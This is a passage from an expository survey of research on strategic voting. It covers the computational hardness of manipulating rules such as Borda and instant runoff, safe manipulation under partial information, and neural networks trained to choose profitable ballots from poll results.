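Bartholdi and colleagues had already proved the same for a version of Copeland's rule with a tie-break from chess tournaments, which favours the candidate whose defeated opponents have the highest total score. Helping one candidate win a head-to-head contest can raise the tie-break score of a rival who has beaten her. Their proof uses elections in which one voter can decide g tied contests, for any number g, so there are 2^g possible combinations of results. Finding a combination that elects the voter's candidate amounts to solving a logic problem known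 to be NP-hard.

*Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules* (Narodytska, Walsh and Xia, 2011) added both rules to the list of those that are hard for a single voter to manipulate. Baldwin's rule resembles Nanson's but removes only the candidate with the lowest Borda score in each round. Both use only Borda scores, and a single voter can manipulate the Borda rule itself efficiently, so the difficulty comes from the rounds of elimination.

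### Two voters under Borda

Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011) proved in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* that Borda becomes NP-hard to manipulate when two voters work together. In one of their examples, two voters have ranked the candidates C, A, B, D and B, C, A, D, which gives A 3 points, B 4, C 5 and D none. Two manipulators want to elect D, who wins ties. If both put D first, D has 6 points, so A can receive at most 3 more, B at most 2 and C at most 1. That leaves room for 6 points, and the manipulators must give the three rivals exactly 6, because each ballot awards them 2, 1 and 0. The ballots D, B, A, C and D, A, C, B meet these limits exactly. With many candidates, such ballots are hard to find.

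An older method called Reverse fills in one ballot at a time, putting the wanted candidate first and the others in reverse order of their current scores. It needs three manipulators here instead of two. But Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein had already proved that Reverse never needs more than one manipulator above the minimum in a Borda election. NP-hardness therefore gives Borda very little protection against a large group, because the only hard question is whether the group needs, say, 40 members or 41.

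### When there are few candidates

If everyone has one equal vote, these hardness results depend on the number of candidates growing without limit. When the number is fixed, a single manipulator can try every ranking, as Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang (2007) point out in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*. Six candidates can be ranked in 720 ways and ten in 3,628,800. A computer that counts the election 100,000 times a second could try all the rankings of ten candidates in about 36 seconds.

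For instant runoff, Conitzer and colleagues give a much faster method. It follows the count round by round and considers the voter's ballot only when her vote could save the candidate who is about to drop out. At that point there are two possibilities, to save the candidate or let her go. If the voter saves her, the vote stays with that candidate until she is eliminated, so there is no choice to make in the next round. If T(k) is the largest number of steps the method can need with k candidates left, then

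T(k) ≤ 2 + T(k−1) + T(k−2).

This is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers with 2 added, so the work grows by a factor of about 1.62 per candidate. Over ten candidates, that multiplies to less than 123. In the eleven-voter election above, the only choice in the first round is whether to save C, and saving C elects B.

A group of manipulators has more combinations of ballots to try than a single voter does. Ten manipulators can combine their ballots in 3,003 ways with three candidates and in about 250 trillion ways with five. For any fixed number of candidates, the total grows only polynomially with the size of the group, so the problem officially counts as easy, though that label can be as misleading as "hard".

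When votes have different weights, as those of shareholders or party blocs in a parliament do, the problem is NP-hard even with three or four candidates. It then matters which manipulator casts which ballot. The table combines results from Conitzer and colleagues, Davies and colleagues, Narodytska and colleagues, and a survey, *AI's War on Manipulation* by Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010). It shows the smallest number of manipulators for which the problem is NP-hard when votes are equal, and the smallest number of candidates for which it is NP-hard for a group when votes are unequal.

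| Rule | Equal votes, unlimited candidates | Unequal votes |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Never hard | Never hard |
| Antiplurality | Never hard | 3 candidates |
| Two-round runoff | Never hard | 3 candidates |
| Borda | 2 manipulators | 3 candidates |
| Minimax | 2 manipulators | 4 candidates |
| Nanson | 1 manipulator | 4 candidates |
| Baldwin | 1 manipulator | 3 candidates |
| Instant runoff | 1 manipulator | 3 candidates |

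The two columns rank the rules differently. Nanson is harder than Borda when votes are equal, but with three candidates and unequal votes, Borda is hard and Nanson isn't. Choosing between rules on these grounds alone would therefore be rash.

### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a quick method could still work in 99% of elections. Bartholdi and colleagues conceded this in 1989. They also conceded that real elections might be too small or too regular to be hard, and that good shortcuts might exist, but they replied that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is a worst-case result too. That reply was fair at the time, but it left open how often manipulation is hard.

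Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, argued that no sensible rule makes manipulation hard most of the time. Their argument applies to elections with two properties. First, the manipulators can elect either of exactly two candidates. Second, if they all rank one of these two first and the other last, the one they rank last doesn't win. To find both possible winners, the manipulators start with any ballots and see who wins. They then rank that winner last and try each other candidate first. When they reach the second possible winner, she must win. With m candidates, this takes at most m counts. So if 95% of the elections a rule is likely to face have both properties, an efficient method succeeds in at least 95% of the elections it is likely to face.

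Conitzer and Sandholm found in simulations that common rules usually meet these conditions. Faliszewski and Procaccia consider the first condition more controversial, and note that the simulations covered only particular probability models and few candidates. The six-voter Borda election meets the second condition but fails the first, since the last voter can elect A, B or C. If she puts A first and B last, either A or C wins, depending on how she orders the other two candidates.

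Conitzer and Sandholm also suggested getting around their own result by using a rule whose winner is hard to compute. A manipulator has to count the election many times, while the election office has to count it only once, though even that one count would be very hard.

Faliszewski and Procaccia describe a result by Procaccia and Rosenschein about rules that give points for positions. Under fairly general assumptions about the votes, a group much smaller than the square root of the number of other voters can almost never manipulate the election. A group much larger than that almost always can, and in an obvious way, such as putting its candidate first and spreading the last places evenly among the rivals. Xia and Conitzer extended this result to many other rules, including instant runoff. Hard cases could therefore be common only when the group's size is close to the square root of the number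 of other voters.

Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, tested group manipulation under antiplurality, with three candidates and votes of unequal weight. Each voter votes against one candidate, so the group must split its votes between the two rivals so that each has at least as much weight against them as the group's preferred candidate. Walsh generated 10,000 elections for each combination of settings. With n other voters and m manipulators, the chance that the group could elect its candidate was close to 1 − (2/3)e^(−m/√n), which is one third with no manipulators and about 75% with √n of them. Even with √n manipulators, a standard algorithm solved every election after very little search.

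Walsh's explanation is that once a group is large enough to affect the result, the totals are usually so far apart that the group doesn't need to divide its weight precisely. He found hard cases when he constructed deadlocked elections. In these, everyone else votes against the candidate the manipulators want, and the manipulators have exactly twice the others' total weight, so they win only if they can split their own weight into two equal halves. But adding one voter who chose at random, with a weight similar to a manipulator's, made the problem easy again.

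### Instant runoff with 128 candidates

Walsh then turned to instant runoff, the best-known rule that is NP-hard for a single voter to manipulate. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh, 2010) uses an improved version of Conitzer and colleagues' method. The improved version abandons a line of search as soon as the candidate the manipulator wants to elect is eliminated, and it stops once it finds a successful manipulation. With 128 candidates and 128 other voters under impartial culture, it took an average of 177 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer to find a manipulation or prove that there was none. The original method took almost two hours.

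With a fixed number of voters, the work of searching for a profitable ballot grew by a factor of only 1.008 per candidate, far below the worst case of 1.62. The work grows faster when voters and candidates increase together. Walsh's results from 64 to 128 of each imply a factor of about 1.08 per candidate, which would eventually become an obstacle. However, the search was slow only in elections with many voters and many candidates, where one voter could almost never change the result.

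Walsh also tried correlated votes and two sets of real rankings. In one, ten teams of scientists had ranked 32 possible trajectories for a NASA spacecraft. The other came from a hiring committee at the University of California, Irvine. He resampled both to produce elections of different sizes, and these were also easy to solve. Elections in which a group of manipulators all cast the same ballot were easy too, and larger groups needed less computation than smaller ones. Walsh tested millions of elections in total, and almost every one was easy to solve.

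### Shortcuts for Borda and Nanson

Davies and colleagues tested fast, approximate methods for finding ballots that let a group manipulate a Borda election, using elections with 4 to 128 candidates. Their best method, Average Fit, repeatedly picks the rival that can receive the most points per unfilled ballot without beating the group's preferred candidate, then gives that rival the largest available score that stays within this limit. Under impartial culture, Average Fit found the smallest possible group of manipulators in 99% of the 32,502 elections for which they could establish the minimum, compared with 75% for another method, Reverse. When votes were correlated, Average Fit found the minimum more than 99% of the time.

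Narodytska and colleagues applied the same methods to Nanson and Baldwin, using 3,000 small elections with five candidates and five other voters. Under impartial culture, Average Fit found the smallest group in 99.8% of elections under Borda, but only 78% under Nanson and 76% under Baldwin. They also constructed seven-candidate elections in which Reverse, under Baldwin, uses more voters than the minimum, and the excess grows in proportion to the electorate. This cannot happen under Borda.

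They conclude that Nanson and Baldwin are harder than Borda to manipulate in practice. That is true when the manipulator relies on these shortcuts, but in the small elections they found the true minimum by exhaustive search, and a manipulator could do the same. If a shortcut fails in an election that small, she only needs some more computing time. Neural networks have also learned to manipulate Nanson from limited information, even though manipulating it is NP-hard.

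### Does hardness protect a rule?

When Faliszewski and Procaccia reviewed this research in 2010, they judged that all the work on typical cases suggested no reasonable rule is usually hard to manipulate, but they did not consider the matter settled. The strongest results, the quantitative versions of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, assume impartial culture, and real votes have more structure. Walsh's tests on correlated and real rankings give some reason to doubt that structure makes manipulation harder, although he tested only a few kinds.

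Researchers still cite NP-hardness in instant runoff's favour, as De Panafieu and colleagues did in 2026. They add that the best exact method for a group of manipulators takes time proportional to m! × n, for m candidates and n voters. This is a serious obstacle with 14 candidates, when m! is about 87 billion, but not with five, when it is 120.

NP-hardness provides practically no protection against a voter who knows the other ballots, has a computer and faces ten candidates or fewer. Instant runoff and Nanson do well in the earlier comparisons because voters seldom have an opportunity to manipulate them, and the figures in those comparisons would be the same if finding the right ballot took no effort. Hardness could still matter to an organisation that ranks dozens of options, or to blocs with unequal votes in a near-deadlock.

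NP-hardness is also a poor guide to what people find difficult. Finding a profitable ballot in the six-voter Borda election is easy in theory, but someone without a computer might well miss it, because only one of the 24 possible ballots works and the obvious choice backfires. They might well miss it in the eleven-voter instant runoff election too, even with only three candidates, because the voter has to see that she can elect B by putting C first.

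Knowing the other ballots is the more demanding requirement. Suppose voter 3 in the Borda election had ranked C above A. The sixth voter's computed ballot, A, D, C, B, would then have elected C, while a sincere ballot would still have elected B.

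## How much must a voter know before misreporting is safe?

In the six-voter Borda election from the last section, the ballot computed for the sixth voter elects either A, her favourite, or C, her third choice, depending on how voter 3 ranks A and C. Suppose she knows the other four ballots but not which of the two rankings voter 3 will submit. No other ballot she could cast elects A in either case, so she can either vote sincerely and be certain of B, her second choice, or cast the computed ballot and risk C for a chance at A.

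In *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011) represent what a voter knows by an information set, which contains every profile of the other voters' ballots consistent with her knowledge. An insincere ballot is a dominating, or safe, manipulation if it does at least as well for her as her sincere ballot in every profile in the set, and better in at least one. The sixth voter's information set contains two profiles, and she has no safe manipulation. If a voter knows every other ballot, her set contains one profile, so a manipulation is safe exactly when it is profitable.

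At the other extreme, a voter with no information has no safe manipulation under Borda or any Condorcet-consistent rule. The same is true of every points rule if there are at least 6(m − 2) other voters, where m is the number of candidates. Under most rules, learning who is ahead before she votes doesn't help her either. Learning the candidates' current scores often does, because under a rule that only adds up points, the totals are as useful to her as the ballots themselves.

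Opinion polls provide this kind of information. *Voter Response to Iterated Poll Information* (Reijngoud and Endriss, 2012) studies how voters respond to polls that report the winner, the scores or the head-to-head majorities. The type of poll matters in the nine-voter election from the first section, where the lone C voter can elect B instead of A under plurality.

If a poll tells her only that A is ahead among the other eight voters, A and C could still have three first places each and B two. In that case a sincere vote would elect C, while a vote for B would leave all three tied and elect A, her last choice. Knowing which candidate a majority prefers in each pair doesn't rule this out either, because ballots with those first places could produce the same pairwise results as the real ones, with A and B tied and both ahead of C. But if the poll reports four first places for A, four for B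 and none for C, voting for B is certain to help her.

Conitzer and colleagues also consider a voter who knows all but at most four pairwise comparisons on each ballot. Determining whether she has a safe manipulation is NP-hard under Borda and minimax but easy under plurality and antiplurality. They conclude that limiting voters' information is a promising way to prevent strategic voting.

That conclusion holds only if voters refuse every risk. Under Borda, burying B was a good bet for the A voter who knew only the first places, but it counts as unsafe because it could occasionally hurt her.

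### When like-minded voters have the same idea

Misreporting can be risky even for a voter who knows everyone's preferences, if others with the same preferences may misreport too. Slinko and White (2013), in *Is it ever safe to vote strategically?*, study voters with identical rankings who are all considering the same insincere ballot, while everyone else votes sincerely. They call the ballot safe if these voters never end up worse off than under sincere voting, however many of them cast it.

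In one of Slinko and White's examples, four voters use Borda with alphabetical tie-breaking. Two rank the candidates A, B, C, one ranks them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, B, A. If everyone is sincere, B wins with 5 points to A's 4 and C's 3. If one of the two voters who prefer A submits A, C, B, all three candidates tie on 4 and A wins. If both do, C, their last choice, wins with 5 points. Slinko and White call this overshooting. In a larger example with 94 voters, between four and eight voters can elect their favourite by burying a rival, but ten or more elect their last choice.

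Misreporting can also backfire if too few voters do it. In a Borda election with five candidates, sincere voting gives C 110 points, E 109 and B 102. Some voters rank the candidates A, B, C, D, E. Each of them who instead submits B, A, D, C, E gives B one more point and C one fewer. If eight or more do so, B wins, and they prefer B to C. If only two to six do so, C falls behind E but B does not overtake E, so E, their last choice, wins.

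Compromising under plurality carries no such risk, because the extra votes can only help the compromise candidate, and they come from a candidate who was losing anyway. Slinko and White give the example of Nader supporters in 2000 who preferred Gore to Bush. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, and 97,488 people there voted for Nader. Those who preferred Gore to Bush could have switched to Gore without worrying about how many others would join them.

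Slinko and White also strengthen the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. They show that every rule it covers has a profile in which a voter can gain by misreporting alone, using a ballot that remains safe however many like-minded voters copy it. The risk of poor coordination may therefore deter some manipulations, but every such rule still allows some that are safe from it.

### Counting the ballots a voter must see

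Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, measure the information a manipulator needs by counting ballots. A rule's RAT-degree ("risk-avoiding truthful") is the smallest number of other voters' ballots that can be enough, once known, for a safe manipulation whatever the remaining ballots are. A strategy-proof rule has degree n, the number of voters. Degree 0 means someone can misreport safely without knowing any other ballots. An auction in which the highest bidder pays her own bid has degree 0, because a truthful bid never earns a profit, so bidding slightly less can't hurt.

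For plurality with nine voters and alphabetical tie-breaking, the RAT-degree is 5. The proof that four ballots are never enough uses an argument from *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (Yoshimura, 2026). Suppose a voter knows four of the other ballots, her favourite is P, and she is considering a vote for S. Her ballot and the four unknown ones make up a majority, so P wins if all five go to P, and S wins if all five go to S. If the five ballots switch from P to S one at a time, P must stop winning at one of the switches. The ballot that switches then could be hers, with the four unknown ballots divided as they are at that step. In that case a sincere vote elects P and a vote for S doesn't, so voting for S is unsafe.

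Knowing five other ballots can be enough to make misreporting safe, as the lone C voter in the nine-voter election shows. Suppose she sees all four A ballots and one B ballot. Even if the other three voters choose C, C only ties with A on four votes and loses the tie-break. A sincere vote therefore elects A however those three vote. Voting for B also elects A unless all three choose B, in which case B wins. So misreporting cannot hurt her, and it helps her in this election because the other three do choose B.

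The degree describes the manipulator's best case. In this election, only 8 of the 56 possible sets of five other ballots would tell her enough to vote for B safely, whereas any six of the other eight ballots would be enough.

For points rules in general, Hartman and colleagues prove that the degree lies between roughly n/m and n/2 in large electorates. Plurality is at the top of this range and antiplurality at the bottom. With 100 voters and five candidates, the degree is 51 for plurality and between 19 and 21 for antiplurality, and the general bounds place Borda somewhere from 19 to 51. (These figures treat a tie as a separate result. With a fixed tie-break, plurality's degree is 50.)

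Antiplurality does badly because a few ballots can rule out a candidate. The 100 voters cast at most 100 last places, an average of no more than 20 per candidate. If a voter sees 21 ballots that put E last, some other candidate must have fewer last places than E, so E can't win. If she likes E least, she can safely put her second-worst candidate last instead. The only change this can make is to replace that candidate as the winner with one she likes better.

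### Rarely manipulable, but easy to manipulate safely

A rule can be manipulable in very few profiles and still require almost no information to manipulate. Yoshimura's example is a rule that keeps a status quo, Z, unless all voters put the same other candidate first. Maus, Peters and Storcken proved in 2007 that, with at least three candidates and more voters than candidates, this rule has the fewest manipulable profiles of any rule that uses only voters' first choices, treats all voters alike and lets every candidate win in some profile.

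Suppose there are nine voters and the other candidates are X and Y. A single voter can gain only if the other eight all put X first and she ranks the candidates Y, X, Z, or the same with X and Y swapped. This happens in one profile in 2,187.

Yet a voter whose ranking is Y, X, Z needs to see only one ballot for X to misreport safely. Unanimity for Y is then impossible, so a sincere vote would leave Z in place. Voting for X either elects X or also leaves Z in place, so it is safe and may help. If she sees no ballots, voting for X is unsafe, because everyone else might vote for Y. The RAT-degree is therefore 1, however many voters there are.

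Yoshimura also describes a rule with the opposite properties. It numbers three candidates 0, 1 and 2 and elects any unanimous favourite. Otherwise it adds up the numbers of the voters' first choices, divides by 3 and elects the candidate whose number is the remainder. If a voter doesn't know at least one of the other ballots, the other voters' total might be a multiple of 3, in which case her own vote decides the winner and misreporting would make her favourite lose. But if she knows every ballot and her favourite is losing, she can make that candidate win by voting differently, except in some cases where all the other voters agree.

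| Nine voters, three candidates | Manipulable profiles | Ballots a voter must see |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo unless unanimous | 0.05% | 1 |
| Plurality, alphabetical ties | 27.6% | 5 |
| Remainder rule | Over 99% | 8 |

The two measures rank these rules in opposite orders. Neither extreme rule is attractive, because the status-quo rule almost never elects anyone but Z, and under the remainder rule a candidate can lose by gaining support.

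The status-quo rule also shows that a safe misreport may be very unlikely to help the voter. After she has seen one ballot for X, voting for X helps her only if the other seven voters all choose X, which has a probability of one in 2,187 under impartial culture. A cautious voter might still do it, because it cannot leave her worse off. Many ballots could then be insincere even though hardly any of them changed the result.

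Yoshimura proves that the degree can't exceed half the number of voters, rounded up, for a broad class of rules that use only first places. These rules treat voters alike, elect any unanimous favourite, and keep the winner when another voter switches to that candidate. Suppose a voter has seen half the ballots, and they rule out her favourite but leave at least two other candidates possible. If she likes one of those candidates second best and is indifferent among the rest, she can safely vote for her second choice. A rule could prevent this only if every possible set of half the ballots either settled the result or left every candidate with a chance, and no rule in the class meets this condition.

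A rule in this class reaches the limit if it always elects a candidate whom a majority puts first. Plurality with a fixed tie-break does this, and so does the median rule when the number of voters is odd. Voters can manipulate the median rule when preferences aren't single-peaked. Arribillaga and Massó compare rules by the sets of preferences that can ever give a voter an opportunity to manipulate, and by this criterion the median rule is among the most manipulable of its type. Yet a voter needs more information to manipulate it safely than to manipulate any other rule of that type.

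The limit also applies when a committee votes on several applicants and admits each one who reaches a quota. If there are n voters and every applicant faces the same quota q, the degree is the smaller of q and n − q + 1. With nine voters, the degree is 5 under simple majority and 1 under unanimity.

### Comparing only the best and worst cases

A voter may not think through every possible profile. *Obvious Manipulations* (Troyan and Morrill, 2020) proposed a test for voters who know which results each ballot could lead to but consider only the best and the worst of them. A profitable manipulation is obvious if the voter prefers its worst possible result to the worst possible result of a sincere ballot, or its best possible result to the best possible result of a sincere ballot.

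Aziz and Lam (2021), in *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules*, applied this test to voting. If there are at least three voters and a rule always elects a candidate whom all voters but one put first, no manipulation is obvious. Whatever ballot one voter submits, the others could still elect anybody, so all her ballots have the same best and worst possible results. Plurality, two-round runoff, instant runoff and all Condorcet-consistent rules pass the test for this reason. Borda also passes, although it doesn't always elect such a candidate when there are few voters and many candidates.

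Antiplurality fails if there are at least two more candidates than voters. Suppose a committee of three chooses among five candidates with alphabetical tie-breaking, and one member ranks them B, C, D, A, E. The three members can put at most three candidates last, so the winner is the alphabetically first candidate whom nobody puts last. If she truthfully puts E last, her worst possible result is A. If she puts A last instead, E cannot win, because the other two members cannot put B, C and D all last. Her worst possible result is then D, which she prefers to A. Aziz and Lam show that rules giving one point to each of a voter's top k candidates fail in the same way exactly when n ≤ (m − 2)/(m − k), for n voters and m candidates.

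The test barely distinguishes between the common rules, because a single voter rarely has enough power to rule out any result. Even plurality passes, although many people consider it one of the easiest rules to manipulate. An obvious manipulation can also be unsafe. Yoshimura describes a three-voter rule that elects B if anyone votes for B, A if at least two voters choose A and nobody chooses B, and C otherwise. A voter who ranks the candidates A, B, C can guarantee B by voting for it, which improves her worst case from C to B. But if the other two voters choose A, her vote for B prevents her favourite from winning.

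Conversely, the status-quo rule passes the test even though knowing one ballot can make a misreport safe. The two approaches agree on voting by quota. *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules* (2022) shows that a quota rule passes when every quota is between 2 and n − 1. Yoshimura proves that this is also the condition for a RAT-degree of at least 2.

Groups have more power than single voters to rule out outcomes. In *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026) consider groups whose members know one another's preferences but nothing about how outsiders will vote. Suppose five voters use plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking, and three of them rank A last. Of these three, two rank B first and one ranks C first. If they vote sincerely and both outsiders vote for A, A and B tie and A wins. If all three vote for B, B is certain to win, so they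 can see the advantage without a poll.

Arribillaga and colleagues prove that some group of just over half the voters has an obvious manipulation under every rule that always elects a majority's favourite. The result holds for at least three voters and three candidates, except with exactly four voters and three candidates, where Borda is immune. Groups of less than half the voters never have one under these rules. A rule that no individual can obviously manipulate therefore offers little protection against a majority that has split its votes.

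### Not knowing the rule

A voter could also know every ballot but not how the votes will be counted. Holliday and Pacuit (2019), in *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method*, imagine a hiring committee whose chair has chosen one of several reasonable rules without telling the members which. One of their examples has five voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
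| 2 | C | B | A |
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 1 | B | A | C |

Under instant runoff, B drops out and A wins. If one of the C voters submits B, A, C, C drops out instead and B wins, which she prefers. But under Borda, a sincere ballot elects C, her favourite, and the same misreport elects A, her last choice. The misreport is therefore unsafe if she doesn't know which of the two rules the chair has picked.

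Holliday and Pacuit call a manipulation sure if it improves the result under every rule the chair might have chosen. With four voters and three candidates, someone has a profitable manipulation in 25% of profiles under Borda and 15% under Nanson, but nobody ever has a sure manipulation if the rule could be either. They prove that this holds for three candidates and any larger number of voters. (These results leave ties unbroken and count a set of winners as better only if none of its members is worse for the voter than any of the previous winners.)

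The protection weakens with more candidates. With four candidates and three voters, sure manipulations exist even when the voter doesn't know whether the rule is Borda, Baldwin or Nanson. In one profile with four candidates and four voters, the same misreport improves the result under ten common rules, including plurality, Borda, minimax and instant runoff.

Uncertainty about the rule is less effective at preventing misreporting when voters need only a safe manipulation, which helps under at least one of the possible rules and does no harm under the others. With seven voters and three candidates, more profiles offer a safe manipulation when the rule could be either Borda or instant runoff than when voters know which of the two it is. This is because a ballot that helps under one rule and changes nothing under the other is worth casting whichever rule the chair has chosen. With six voters,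 safe manipulation is rarer when the rule could be either Coombs or instant runoff than under either rule alone, but this does not hold with seven voters.

Holliday and Pacuit consider secrecy about the rule implausible in a democratic election but realistic in a committee, provided the chair fixes the rule before seeing the ballots. Hartman and colleagues mention openly using chance to remove every safe manipulation. With some small probability, the winner is the favourite of a randomly drawn voter, and otherwise plurality decides. Anyone who abandons her favourite then risks being the voter drawn. Even a probability of one in a million would make every such misreport unsafe, but few voters would let so small a risk stop them.

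## Can a neural network learn to manipulate from poll information?

A voter who accepts only safe manipulations misses some that would benefit her on average. To find those, she has to work out which ballot gives her the best outcome on average, given the poll result, and calculating this directly is often infeasible. Holliday and colleagues take the case of six candidates and 20 other voters, who can fill in their ballots in about 7.5 × 10³⁸ ways, ignoring who casts which ballot. A poll that reports only the winner of each of the 15 head-to-head contests has at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible results, since no contest can tie with 21 voters. On average, then, each poll result is consistent with more than 10³⁴ of the ways the others could vote.

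Holliday and colleagues trained neural networks to choose ballots using poll information and measured how much the networks gained. The published version covers over 100,000 networks and eight rules: plurality, Borda, instant runoff, minimax, Nanson, Black, Split Cycle and Stable Voting. A network's average gain combines how often an opportunity to manipulate arises, how reliably the network finds it and how much it is worth.

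### From a poll to a ballot

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, arranged in layers of simple units. Here, its input is one voter's utilities for the candidates and the results of a poll. Its output is a probability for each possible ranking, and the voter submits the ranking with the highest probability. With six candidates, there are 720 possible rankings, including the sincere one.

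The study used six kinds of poll. The table shows what each would report in the nine-voter election from the first section, where four voters rank the candidates A, B, C; four rank them B, A, C; and one ranks them C, B, A.

| Poll | Report in the nine-voter election |
|---|---|
| First-place scores | A 4, B 4, C 1 |
| First-place order | A and B level, C behind |
| Majorities | B beats A, A beats C, B beats C |
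| Margins | B beats A by 1, A beats C by 7, B beats C by 7 |
| Order of margins | B's win over A is the narrowest, the other two are equal |
| Sincere winners | A and B under plurality, B under Borda, minimax or instant runoff |

Everyone except the manipulator votes sincerely. The elections have 5, 6, 10, 11, 20 or 21 voters and three to six candidates. Holliday and colleagues trained a separate network for each combination of rule, number of voters, number of candidates, poll and network size. They trained 29,952 networks for each probability model, not counting those from repeating parts of the experiment with fresh elections and different starting values.

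They used three probability models. In the uniform utility model, every voter's utility for every candidate is a random number between 0 and 1, so the rankings follow impartial culture. In a Mallows model, the more pairs of candidates a ranking orders differently from a reference ranking, the less likely it is. The third is the spatial model described earlier, with voters and candidates scattered on a plane.

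### What the networks aim for

During training, a computer with access to the whole profile marked every ranking that would give the voter the best result she could achieve. Training then adjusted the network to put as much probability as possible on the marked rankings. If no misreport helped, the sincere ranking was among them.

For example, this can teach a network to bury in the nine-voter Borda election. If a voter ranks A first and knows only the first-place votes, 256 elections are possible. With alphabetical tie-breaking, the ballot A, C, B is among her best ballots in 254 of them, while a sincere ballot is among the best in only 200. A network trained on these elections would therefore learn to submit A, C, B, although it could not distinguish the elections in which burying helps from the others.

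Holliday and colleagues also tried marking every profitable ranking instead of only the best ones, and the networks performed much the same. Changing the formula for the training error made no substantial difference either.

### Profitability

To score a submitted ballot, the study compares it with the sincere ballot:

profitability = (expected utility of the submitted ballot − expected utility of the sincere ballot) / (utility of the best candidate − utility of the worst candidate)

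The expectation averages over the outcomes of a lottery that breaks ties with equal chances. The division puts all voters on the same scale, so a profitability of 0.05 means the voter gained 5% of the difference between her favourite and her last choice. Sincere voting always scores 0, and a misreport that leaves the voter worse off scores below 0.

The baseline is an ideal manipulator, who knows every other ballot and always submits one of the best rankings for her. Her average profitability reflects both how often she can gain by misreporting and how much she gains each time. Comparing a network's average profitability with hers shows how much of this potential gain remains when the voter has only a poll.

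Suppose the A voter in the Borda example values A at 1, B at 0.5 and C at 0. Burying B gains her 0.5 in 56 of the 256 elections, where A wins instead of B. She loses 1 in one election, where C wins instead of A, and 0.5 in another, where C wins instead of B. Her average profitability is (28 − 1.5)/256, or about 0.104. An ideal manipulator would bury B only in the 56 elections where it helps and average 28/256, or about 0.109. In this example, a voter who knows only the first places therefore gains 95% as much as one with full knowledge.

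Holliday and colleagues tested each network until the standard error of its average profitability fell below 0.0005, using at least 4,096 elections per network and about 36,000 on average. They needed this precision because the profitability averages are small. Even the ideal manipulator's averages are below 0.1, since one voter can't change the result of most elections.

### Size as a measure of difficulty

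The networks come in 26 sizes, from a single layer of four units to three layers of 512, 256 and 128. With six candidates and a poll of majorities, a network with a single layer of four units has about 3,800 parameters, and one with a single layer of 512 has about 391,000.

A very large network can memorise its training examples, even random ones. A small network cannot, so it has to find a pattern that holds across many elections. Researchers in other areas of machine learning commonly find that harder problems need larger networks. Holliday and colleagues therefore treat the network size needed for a positive average profit as a measure of how hard a rule is to manipulate. They say this might matter for people because some earlier research suggests that people easily learn what networks easily learn, and because a committee member could use a network to choose her ballot.

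### Borda is easy, instant runoff is hard

Borda was highly manipulable even when the poll showed only the majorities. Profitable manipulation took smaller networks under Borda than under Stable Voting, whether the networks had one, two or three layers. Black's rule shared some of this weakness because it uses Borda when there is no Condorcet winner. Plurality was also easy to exploit.

The ideal manipulator gained more under instant runoff than under some of the other rules, but networks with limited information gained little. Instant runoff looks worse here than in the earlier counts of three-candidate profiles, where it was among the least manipulable rules. Those counts did not measure the size of the gain or include elections with more candidates.

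Holliday and colleagues found minimax and Split Cycle the least manipulable of the eight rules overall. In a cycle where A beats B by five votes, B beats C by three and C beats A by one, Split Cycle discards C's win over A because it is the narrowest, leaving A undefeated and therefore elected. Minimax also elects A, whose worst defeat is the smallest. With three candidates and no equal margins, the two rules always agree, which helps to explain their similar results.

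Profits are low under minimax and Split Cycle mainly because even a manipulator with full information gains little, and under instant runoff mainly because opportunities are hard to exploit from a poll. When the networks were given the majorities or the margins, they profited only slightly more under minimax and Split Cycle than under instant runoff, but they came closer to the ideal manipulator's profit because that profit was smaller. By the earlier argument about equality between voters, minimax and Split Cycle have the better kind of protection, since it also limits experts. It does not extend to groups, however, which can manipulate minimax considerably more often than instant runoff in the German survey data.

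Large enough networks also profited from manipulating Nanson under the uniform utility and Mallows models. Nanson is NP-hard to manipulate, but that hardness is no obstacle with only six candidates. The networks' task was difficult because they lacked information that the hardness result assumes a manipulator has.

### Which polls help

Under the uniform utility and Mallows models, sufficiently large networks given only the majorities could profit by manipulating all eight rules, though by very different amounts. Exact margins added little except under Borda and Black, where they helped especially with six candidates. Even under those two rules, the order of the margins was about as useful as the margins themselves. A committee member who has a good idea of who would beat whom, and which contests are closest, therefore has most of the useful information in the full table of margins.

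First-place scores were much less useful. They helped against plurality, and against several other rules when there were three candidates. With six candidates, they were enough to manipulate profitably only under plurality and perhaps, barely, Borda. One reason is that first-place scores leave out how voters rank the other five candidates, who can be ordered in 120 ways. Under plurality, knowing only the order of the candidates by first places was about as useful as knowing the scores. An ordinary pre-election poll that asks people for their favourite would therefore be a poor guide to manipulating most ranked rules when there are many candidates.

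Instant runoff generally resists manipulation well, but networks that knew only the sincere winner could still manipulate it for 30% to 40% of the ideal manipulator's gain. Under minimax and Split Cycle, networks with the same information either lost on average or gained barely more than zero.

Knowing the winner's name helps a voter judge how much she could lose by misreporting. If her favourite is winning, she should vote sincerely, but if her last choice is winning, no ballot can make the result worse. In the eleven-voter instant runoff election from the section on computation, a voter who ranks the candidates B, C, A learns that a sincere vote would elect A. She therefore risks nothing by putting C first, and doing so elects B. Under a Condorcet-consistent rule, the same information is often useless. If her last choice is the Condorcet winner, her sincere ballot already ranks every rival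 above that candidate, so she can't prevent the win by changing it.

This probably explains much of the difference between the rules, and it matters in practice because a pollster can easily publish a projected winner after transfers. In absolute terms, instant runoff does resist manipulation by voters with limited information, but it resists least when that information is one of the simplest things a poll can report.

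### More candidates

The ideal manipulator's profit rises with the number of candidates. The networks' profits often rise too, but for most rules only up to four or five candidates when the poll reports majorities or margins. The networks achieve a smaller share of the ideal profit as the number of candidates goes from three to six, so extra candidates make opportunities to manipulate harder to exploit from a poll.

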